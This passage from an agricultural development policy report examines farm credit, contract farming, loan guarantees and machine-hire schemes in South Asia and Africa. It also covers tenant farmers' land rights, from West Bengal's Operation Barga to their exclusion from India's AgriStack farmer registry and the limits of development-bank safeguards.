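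Private hire services do not always develop where there are machines. Pakistan has about 675,000 tractors and 7.4 million farmers, or one tractor for every 11 farmers. Yet *Toward Sustainable Agricultural Mechanization in Pakistan* (Custodio, 2026) finds that many tractors are underused while farmers cannot hire enough of them. Custodio blames a long history of subsidies for buying tractors, which did little to support other machines or train operators. Policy is now moving slowly towards hire services, but women remain largely excluded from the benefits.

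### Buyers who bring credit

A bank that will not accept land held under customary tenure as security may accept a food company's promise to buy the crop. The women who supply Nidhi Pant's company borrowed from the State Bank of India at 6 percent this way. In contract farming, the buyer often provides the credit itself by supplying seed and fertiliser at planting and deducting their cost when it pays for the harvest. Either side can cheat, the farmer by selling to a trader for a better price, or the company by rejecting a good crop when prices have fallen.

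Small farmers' main problem is that they are expensive for companies to deal with. If visiting a farmer and collecting her crop costs the company 20, it pays 40 a tonne when she sells half a tonne and 2 a tonne when she sells ten. The company will prefer the larger seller unless small farmers can deliver together. It will also prefer farmers with water and a road. Because of this selection bias, comparing contract farmers with their neighbours can overstate the contract's effect.

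The World Bank's "productive alliances", which began in Latin America, are meant to solve this with grants. A group of small producers and a buyer agree on a business plan, and the project pays much of the cost of the equipment or training the group needs to carry it out. The group usually has to contribute something too, which helps weed out bad plans. But these requirements exclude farmers who have no savings, belong to no group or grow only enough to eat.

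The GAFSP now gives some of its grants directly to farmers' organisations, so they can store, sell and bargain for their members. AgTechNavigator's *World Bank‑hosted fund unveils $38m boost for smallholder farmers* describes 16 such projects for an estimated 175,000 farmers, an average of about $220 each. A cocoa project in Haiti, which includes replanting and processing, has a budget of about $1,250 for each of its 2,000 farmers, while a savings and credit federation in Sri Lanka will spend $250 on each of 10,000 families. These figures are budgets, as the projects have only just begun. Whether the money reaches the poorer members will depend on who runs each organisation.

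### Sharing the bank's losses

Under a guarantee, the bank still chooses its borrowers, but the guarantee changes which loans are worth making. In an invented example, a bank lends 100 to each of 20 farmers' cooperatives, earning 8 on each loan repaid and losing the full 100 on each default.

| Defaults | Guarantor's share of losses | Bank's profit or loss | Guarantor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | None | −56 | 0 |
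| 2 of 20 | 50% | +44 | 100 |
| 6 of 20 | 90% | +52 | 540 |

A guarantee that covers half the bank's losses lets it lend to cooperatives it would otherwise refuse. If the guarantee covers nine-tenths, the bank makes money even when nearly a third of the cooperatives fail, so it has little reason to check who can repay. A guarantee also achieves nothing if the bank would have made the loan anyway. In the Pakistani survey, 45 of 100 borrowers said they would have made their investment without the loan.

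In September 2026 IFAD and the Bank of Kigali agreed to combine a guarantee of this kind with ordinary lending in Rwanda, where farming receives only 1.3 percent of bank credit. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), IFAD will provide a $9 million loan, $1.8 million to share the risk and $1.2 million for training and advice, and the bank will add $9 million. They expect to strengthen about 215 farmers' organisations, lend to 172 of them and benefit more than 35,000 farmers.

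If the two partners lend out the full $18 million, the average organisation will borrow about $105,000, and the risk-sharing grant will equal a tenth of the loans. That could cover ordinary defaults, but it would cover only a fraction of the losses if borrowers repaid as badly as those of Pakistan's farm bank, which recovered 54 percent of what it was owed in 1999–2000. The Rwandan design has two advantages over the Pakistani one. The Bank of Kigali has its own money at stake, and part of the grant pays to improve the weak accounts and management that make lenders wary of farmers' organisations. As with most guarantees, though, borrowers would normally still owe the money if their crops failed.

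### What AgriConnect and AI-era programmes include

AgriConnect contains several of these designs, and other current programmes contain more.

| Design | Current example | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for small borrowers | Loans to women-led enterprises in Tamil Nadu | Land ceilings in Pakistan |
| Subsidised inputs | Irrigation under AgriConnect; free AI advice in Odisha | Fertiliser and water in Bangladesh |
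| Poor people own the machine | India's drones for women's groups | Landless pump groups |
| A buyer secures the loan | Food companies that buy from Pant's suppliers | Contract farming |
| Shared losses | Credit guarantees in Togo | Too early to judge in Rwanda |

AgriConnect's main measure is the number of farmers reached, which would have hidden the weakness of Pakistan's lending in the 1990s. A lender could truthfully have reported more than 61,000 loans to small farmers, over three-quarters of them for modest improvements such as dairy cows. Only a breakdown of the amounts lent would have shown how much went on tractors. Reporting loans by value, purpose and farm size would cost AgriConnect very little, because lenders already hold most of that information.

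Credit scoring could reduce the need for collateral, which kept many Pakistani women and tenants from borrowing. It would not have solved the bank's other problem, large landowners who could repay their loans but did not. A score based on wealth would have favoured these landowners. One based on past repayment could have identified them, but the bank's managers probably already knew who they were.

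In India's drone programme, as in the landless pump groups, poor people own a machine and charge farmers for its use. The pumps let farmers grow rice in the dry season, so the groups took a share of a crop that would not otherwise have existed. In a normal year, most groups could repay an unsubsidised part of their costs from that share. But much of a drone operator's fee is money that would otherwise have gone to a hired sprayer. Groups that owned AI-controlled pumps or cold stores might be better able to pay for their machines without taking their neighbours' wages.

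## Land rights, farmer registries and safeguards

A cheap loan or a good forecast helps a tenant only as long as she keeps her plot. Laws that promised tenants secure tenure have a poor record in South Asia, and some caused the evictions they were meant to prevent. The Indian state of West Bengal is the best-documented exception. Its methods are worth studying again now that governments are building digital registries and using them to decide who counts as a farmer.

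### How West Bengal registered its sharecroppers

West Bengal had a strong tenancy law on paper from 1955. A sharecropper who registered could keep his plot for life and pass it to his children, provided he paid the landlord's legal share, did not leave the land fallow and did not sublet it. The landlord could normally claim no more than 25 percent of the crop.

*Empowerment and Efficiency* (Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak, 2002) explains why the law failed. Landlords could take land back by saying they would farm it themselves, and they threatened to evict tenants who tried to register. Tenants had to apply without help, and officials usually took the landlord's side in disputes. By the late 1970s only about 15 percent of sharecroppers had registered.

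The earlier example of a landlord choosing between a tenant and hired workers helps explain the threats. He received 50 from his tenant and would have made 45 by farming the land himself, so he kept her. If she registered, the law would cut his share to 25. He would then earn more by evicting her, and the loophole would let him do it. Osmani blames the same fear of tenants' rights for evictions elsewhere in South Asia.

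In 1977 a left-wing government unexpectedly won power in West Bengal. It set strict conditions on when a landlord could reclaim land, and it launched Operation Barga, named after the local word for sharecropping. Officials went from village to village, explained the law to hesitant tenants and offered to register them. The government's village political organisations watched for reprisals. By 1993 about 1.5 million sharecroppers had registered, more than 65 percent of an estimated 2.3 million.

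The surprise election gave landlords little time to prepare, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because they had already had 22 years to evict tenants under the old law. Most landlords probably saw no need to, since a tenant too frightened to register posed no threat to them. By the time officials came to the villages and tenants lost their fear, the government had closed the loophole.

### What the sharecroppers gained

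Banerjee and his co-authors surveyed 480 sharecroppers in 48 villages. Four in five said landlords in their village had threatened to evict tenants before the reform, and 30 percent said a landlord had threatened them or their fathers. After the reform, 96 percent thought it was difficult or impossible to evict a registered tenant. Two-thirds thought the same of unregistered tenants, largely because those tenants could register whenever they wanted.

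The proportion of tenants who kept more than half the crop rose from 17 to 39 percent. Most tenants still got well below the 75 percent the law promised, so they seem to have used the law mainly to bargain for better terms.

The survey covered only people who were still sharecroppers in 1995. Banerjee and colleagues point out that this understates the reform's benefits, because it leaves out tenants who had become owners. But it also leaves out anyone who lost a plot and then lived on wages, which has the opposite effect.

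Some absentee landlords sold their land rather than deal with a registered tenant. In two villages studied by Vikas Rawal, owners sold more than 30 percent of the farmland between 1977 and 1995. The main sellers were large or absentee landowners, and the main buyers were small farmers and sharecroppers. In other Indian states, less land changed hands, and it tended to pass from smaller owners to larger ones.

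Secure tenure could have reduced harvests. A tenant who keeps more of the crop has more reason to work hard, but one who does not fear eviction has less to lose from a bad season. Leaving eviction aside, the model in the paper gives a simple rule for a poor tenant:

chance of a good harvest = tenant's share of the crop ÷ cost of effort

Suppose a good harvest is worth 100, a bad one is worth nothing, and the cost of effort is 1.25. If the landlord and tenant split the harvest equally, the chance of a good harvest is 40 percent and each receives 20 on average. If the tenant keeps three-quarters, the chance rises to 60 percent, and on average she receives 45 and the landlord 15. The average harvest grows from 40 to 60, but the landlord would not offer these terms voluntarily because he loses 5. The gain in output would be smaller if fear of eviction had already made the tenant work harder,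 and larger if security encouraged her to improve the soil.

Before the reform, rice yields had grown at similar rates in West Bengal and neighbouring Bangladesh, which had no such reform. Between 1979 and 1993, they rose by 69 percent in West Bengal and 44 percent in Bangladesh. After adjusting for rainfall, public irrigation and modern rice varieties, Banerjee and colleagues estimated that the reform had raised yields by about 18 percent by 1988–91, compared with about 8 percent without those adjustments. In 1986, shortly before the largest gains appeared, West Bengal began to change how it collected crop statistics.

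They then estimated that sharecroppers' own productivity had risen by 51 percent, assuming that farmers who worked their own land had gained nothing. Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007), in *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, cast doubt on that assumption. They used records from individual farms and also found that registration raised productivity, but the effects on farms without tenants outweighed the direct effects on tenant farms. The 51 percent estimate is therefore probably too high. The evidence that tenants gained security and a larger share of the crop is stronger than the evidence on how much more they grew.

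The rules also reduced efficiency over the long term. *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment?* estimates the loss under West Bengal's arrangements at 25 percent or more and attributes part of it to the ban on subletting. A registered tenant who grew old or found a job in town could not rent the plot to someone who would farm it better. The estimate draws on a listing of 96,000 households and a detailed survey of 1,800 farmers who worked both their own land and a landlord's.

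### Land certificates in Ethiopia

Ethiopia's land certificates mainly protect people who hold land directly from the state, which owns all farmland. Holders have long-term rights to use their plots but cannot sell them, so a certificate cannot lead to the distress sales that Osmani's critics feared.

*Impacts of land certification on tenure security, investment, and land market participation* (Deininger, Ali and Alemu, 2011) uses four rounds of data to compare places that had received certificates with places still waiting for them. This is fairer than a comparison with places that officials had left out of the programme. Certificates made farmers' tenure more secure and led them to invest more in their land, and the benefits were well above the low cost of registration.

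Farmers also took part more in the rental market, probably because certificate holders have less reason to fear that a tenant will keep the plot. This is an advantage over West Bengal's ban on subletting. Whether it helps the poorest depends on whether the tenant is a landless family or a neighbour who already has more land and oxen.

### India's registry of landholders

Operation Barga's officials looked for the people who farmed the land, while AgriStack, India's digital system for farm services, starts from land ownership records. It combines a farmer registry with village maps and a record of the crops on each plot. States had issued 116.4 million farmer IDs by the end of November 2026, according to IANS's *India creates 11.64 crore farmer IDs ahead of target under AgriStack* (2026), up from about 84 million at the start of February.

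Registered farmers can gain a lot. They use their ID for loans, crop insurance, disaster relief and sales to the government at guaranteed prices. *Digital Public Infrastructure for Agriculture*, by the international crop research institute ICRISAT, reports that lenders can use AgriStack's land and crop records to approve a loan in under 30 minutes instead of weeks. After crop losses in 2025, the state of Maharashtra paid 8.9 million farmers more than 140 billion rupees within five days, an average of about 15,700 rupees each.

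Tenant farmers are mostly outside the registry. The Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Digital Identities to Farmers* (2026), a written answer to parliament, states that the registry covers landholding farmers and that each state can decide whether to add tenants. The software can already enrol tenants, so leaving them out is a policy choice. MicroSave's *The building blocks of AgriStack state farmer registry* (2025) reports that the national government plans to include them.

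Meanwhile, farmers increasingly need the ID. Fourteen states require it for PM-KISAN, a national cash payment to farmers, according to The News Minute's *Adivasi farmers fear dependence on digitisation will affect access*. Chhattisgarh has reportedly stopped farmers without an ID from selling rice to the state.

Even farmers with a land title can be left out of a farmer registry. The India Forum's *When Adivasi Farmers Come Face to Face with AgriStack* (2026) describes four Adivasi (indigenous) brothers who shared a title to forest land in Andhra Pradesh. Officials entered only one brother's name when they digitised the record, so the other three cannot register as farmers, although they still farm their portions. Chakradhar Buddha, who co-founded the research group Lib Tech and co-wrote the article, says about 48 percent of the state's forest-title holders have yet to register.

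Women face a similar problem on a much larger scale, because they often farm land recorded in a husband's or father's name. BehanBox, an Indian news site that covers gender, reports that women make up only 23 percent of PM-KISAN's recipients. Crop insurance is open to tenants in principle, but they must show a lease or land record, which women rarely have.

### When the landowner has to agree

The *Telangana Tenant Farmers Survey 2026* (Kaulu Raitula Gurtimpu Sadhana Committee, 2026) has the most detailed figures on tenants. The committee interviewed 1,816 tenants in 57 villages in the southern state of Telangana about state services that depend on the landowner's documents. These services are separate from AgriStack, but they create the same difficulty for tenants.

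| Type of support | Tenants concerned | Received it in their own name |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised urea fertiliser | 1,816 | 40 (2%) |
| Relief after crop losses | 1,548 | 11 (0.7%) |
| Sale of cotton to the state buyer | 1,137 | 77 (7%) |
| Sale of rice to the state, main season of 2025 | 886 | 177 (20%) |

Tenants needed a one-time password from the landowner to buy subsidised urea through a new app. 372 tenants got the urea by using the owner's identity, and the rest paid up to 500 rupees a bag instead of 260. Some people who did not farm used owners' documents to buy subsidised urea and resell it. In 45 cases, the owner kept the disaster relief paid for the tenant's crop.

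The committee campaigns for tenants, and its sample may include too many people with grievances. Still, a biased sample alone is unlikely to explain why only 11 of more than 1,500 people with crop losses received relief directly. In the survey, small tenants also had more trouble than large ones getting owners to cooperate.

Faster bank loans could widen the gap between owners and tenants. All the tenants in the survey relied on private lenders, who typically charged 24 to 36 percent interest, while landowners could get crop loans at no interest. At 30 percent, a tenant who borrows 50,000 rupees for a year pays 15,000 rupees more than a landowner with an interest-free loan of the same size.

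Andhra Pradesh has made the most progress on including tenants. The Hans India's *AP becomes first state to assign unique ID for tenant farmers* reports that the state decided to issue farmer IDs to tenants who hold its cultivator cards. But under a 2019 law, a tenant needs the landowner's approval to get a card, and some owners refuse because they fear losing the land. Policy Circle's *Andhra’s tenant farmers struggle for credit and stability* calls progress with the cards uneven and reports that 60 percent of tenants' loans still come from informal lenders.

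Landlords in Andhra Pradesh can prevent their tenants from registering, which is the main difference from Operation Barga in West Bengal. There, unregistered sharecroppers gained some security because they could register without asking the landlord. Adding tenants to a registry will do little for those who most need help if their landlords can block registration.

Owners' fears have some basis, since registration in West Bengal gave tenants permanent rights. A card that only entitles a tenant to fertiliser, relief and credit for one season would give an owner much less reason to evict her, though it would not protect her if he wanted the land back the next year. The Telangana committee wants the state to issue such cards every season under a 2011 law that the state has never put into practice. Ramachandran similarly proposes in *Digitisation rush* (2026) that AgriStack record separately who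 owns a plot, who farms it this season and who qualifies for a benefit.

AgriStack's crop survey would be a practical place to start recording who farms each plot. It covered more than 369 million plots in the latest winter season, and surveyors could add this information when they note the crop. Some landlords would still pressure tenants not to speak, so officials would need to protect the tenants, as they did in West Bengal.

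### Kerala's platform and other ways to find farmers

The World Bank is supporting a registry of this kind in Kerala. The state's KATHIR platform collects farmers' details and has mapped over 1.1 million hectares of crops. According to the World Bank, it sends farmers advice and helps officials identify farmers, estimate yields and target subsidies and disaster relief.

Satellite images can show officials where coconut trees grow but not who rents the land. Kerala has largely banned farm leases since its land reform of 1970, so many tenants have only an oral agreement that the owner may deny. As a condition of its support, the World Bank could ask the state to report how many tenants and women the platform includes. It could also ask for what Ramachandran calls a non-denial rule, which would guarantee eligible farmers another way to apply when registration fails.

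Governments could avoid land records altogether by using a model to predict from phone records who is poor, but some predictions would be wrong. Suppose a programme can pay 300 of 1,000 households, 300 are poor, and the model identifies 200 of them. The programme would then pay 100 better-off households in place of the other 100 poor ones. Shared phones, which were common among farmers in the Odisha advice trial, would make such errors more likely. A rejected family would also find it harder to challenge a prediction based on its calls than a missing name in a land record.

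### Safeguards written for land purchases

Development banks have their own rules to protect people a project might harm, but most of the rules on land assume that the project needs land. The broadest rules on land are the voluntary guidelines on tenure that the UN Committee on World Food Security adopted in 2012. Under these guidelines, governments should respect all legitimate land rights, including customary rights that the law does not yet protect, and investors should consult the people affected.

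Investors rarely met this standard in the land deals that Lay and colleagues studied. But many of the deals date from before 2012, so they cannot show whether the guidelines changed anything. Lay and colleagues recommend that donors make following the guidelines a condition of any support for farming or land projects.

Companies financed by the IFC must follow its resettlement standard, which requires them to avoid displacing people where they can, pay enough to replace what people lose and help them restore their livelihoods. People without a legal right to the land also qualify for help, though not for compensation for the land itself. The standard does not apply to a sale that the owner was free to refuse. The World Bank's equivalent for loans to governments can protect tenants when such a sale displaces them, but it covers lost income only when the loss results directly from the project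 taking land or restricting its use.

These rules would probably not cover the most likely harms from a software or machinery loan. A landlord who buys a subsidised robot and takes back his own field has not acquired any land for a project. A tenant left out of a registry may lose a relief payment even though the land has not changed hands. Both lenders also require a general assessment of social risks, which could cover these cases, but only if someone asks about tenants before approving the loan.

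People who believe a project has harmed them can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel about loans to governments, or to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman about projects backed by the IFC or MIGA. Both offices can investigate whether the lender followed its own rules, and the ombudsman can also mediate. Neither can order a lender or a company to pay compensation, so people whose complaints are upheld may still receive nothing.

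Complaints about land deals can also come too late. Lay and colleagues found that negotiations took 6.6 years on average, but that in 64 percent of cases the investor began production in the year the deal was concluded. Villagers who hear about a deal only after it is signed may find their fields ploughed before an investigation starts. Complaining is even harder for a tenant displaced by her landlord's new machine, because she would first have to discover that a development lender funded his loan from a local bank.

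Conditions on the loan would protect tenants earlier. Before subsidising a machine, a lender could require a list of everyone who farmed the borrower's land in the previous season, then check a year later whether they were still there. A borrower who had evicted them would have to repay the subsidy. The lender would have to enforce this condition, unlike the World Bank, which failed to enforce its land rules in Morocco and Tunisia. It should also take the list from a crop survey done before the subsidy was announced, so that a landlord could not evict his tenants first and then apply.
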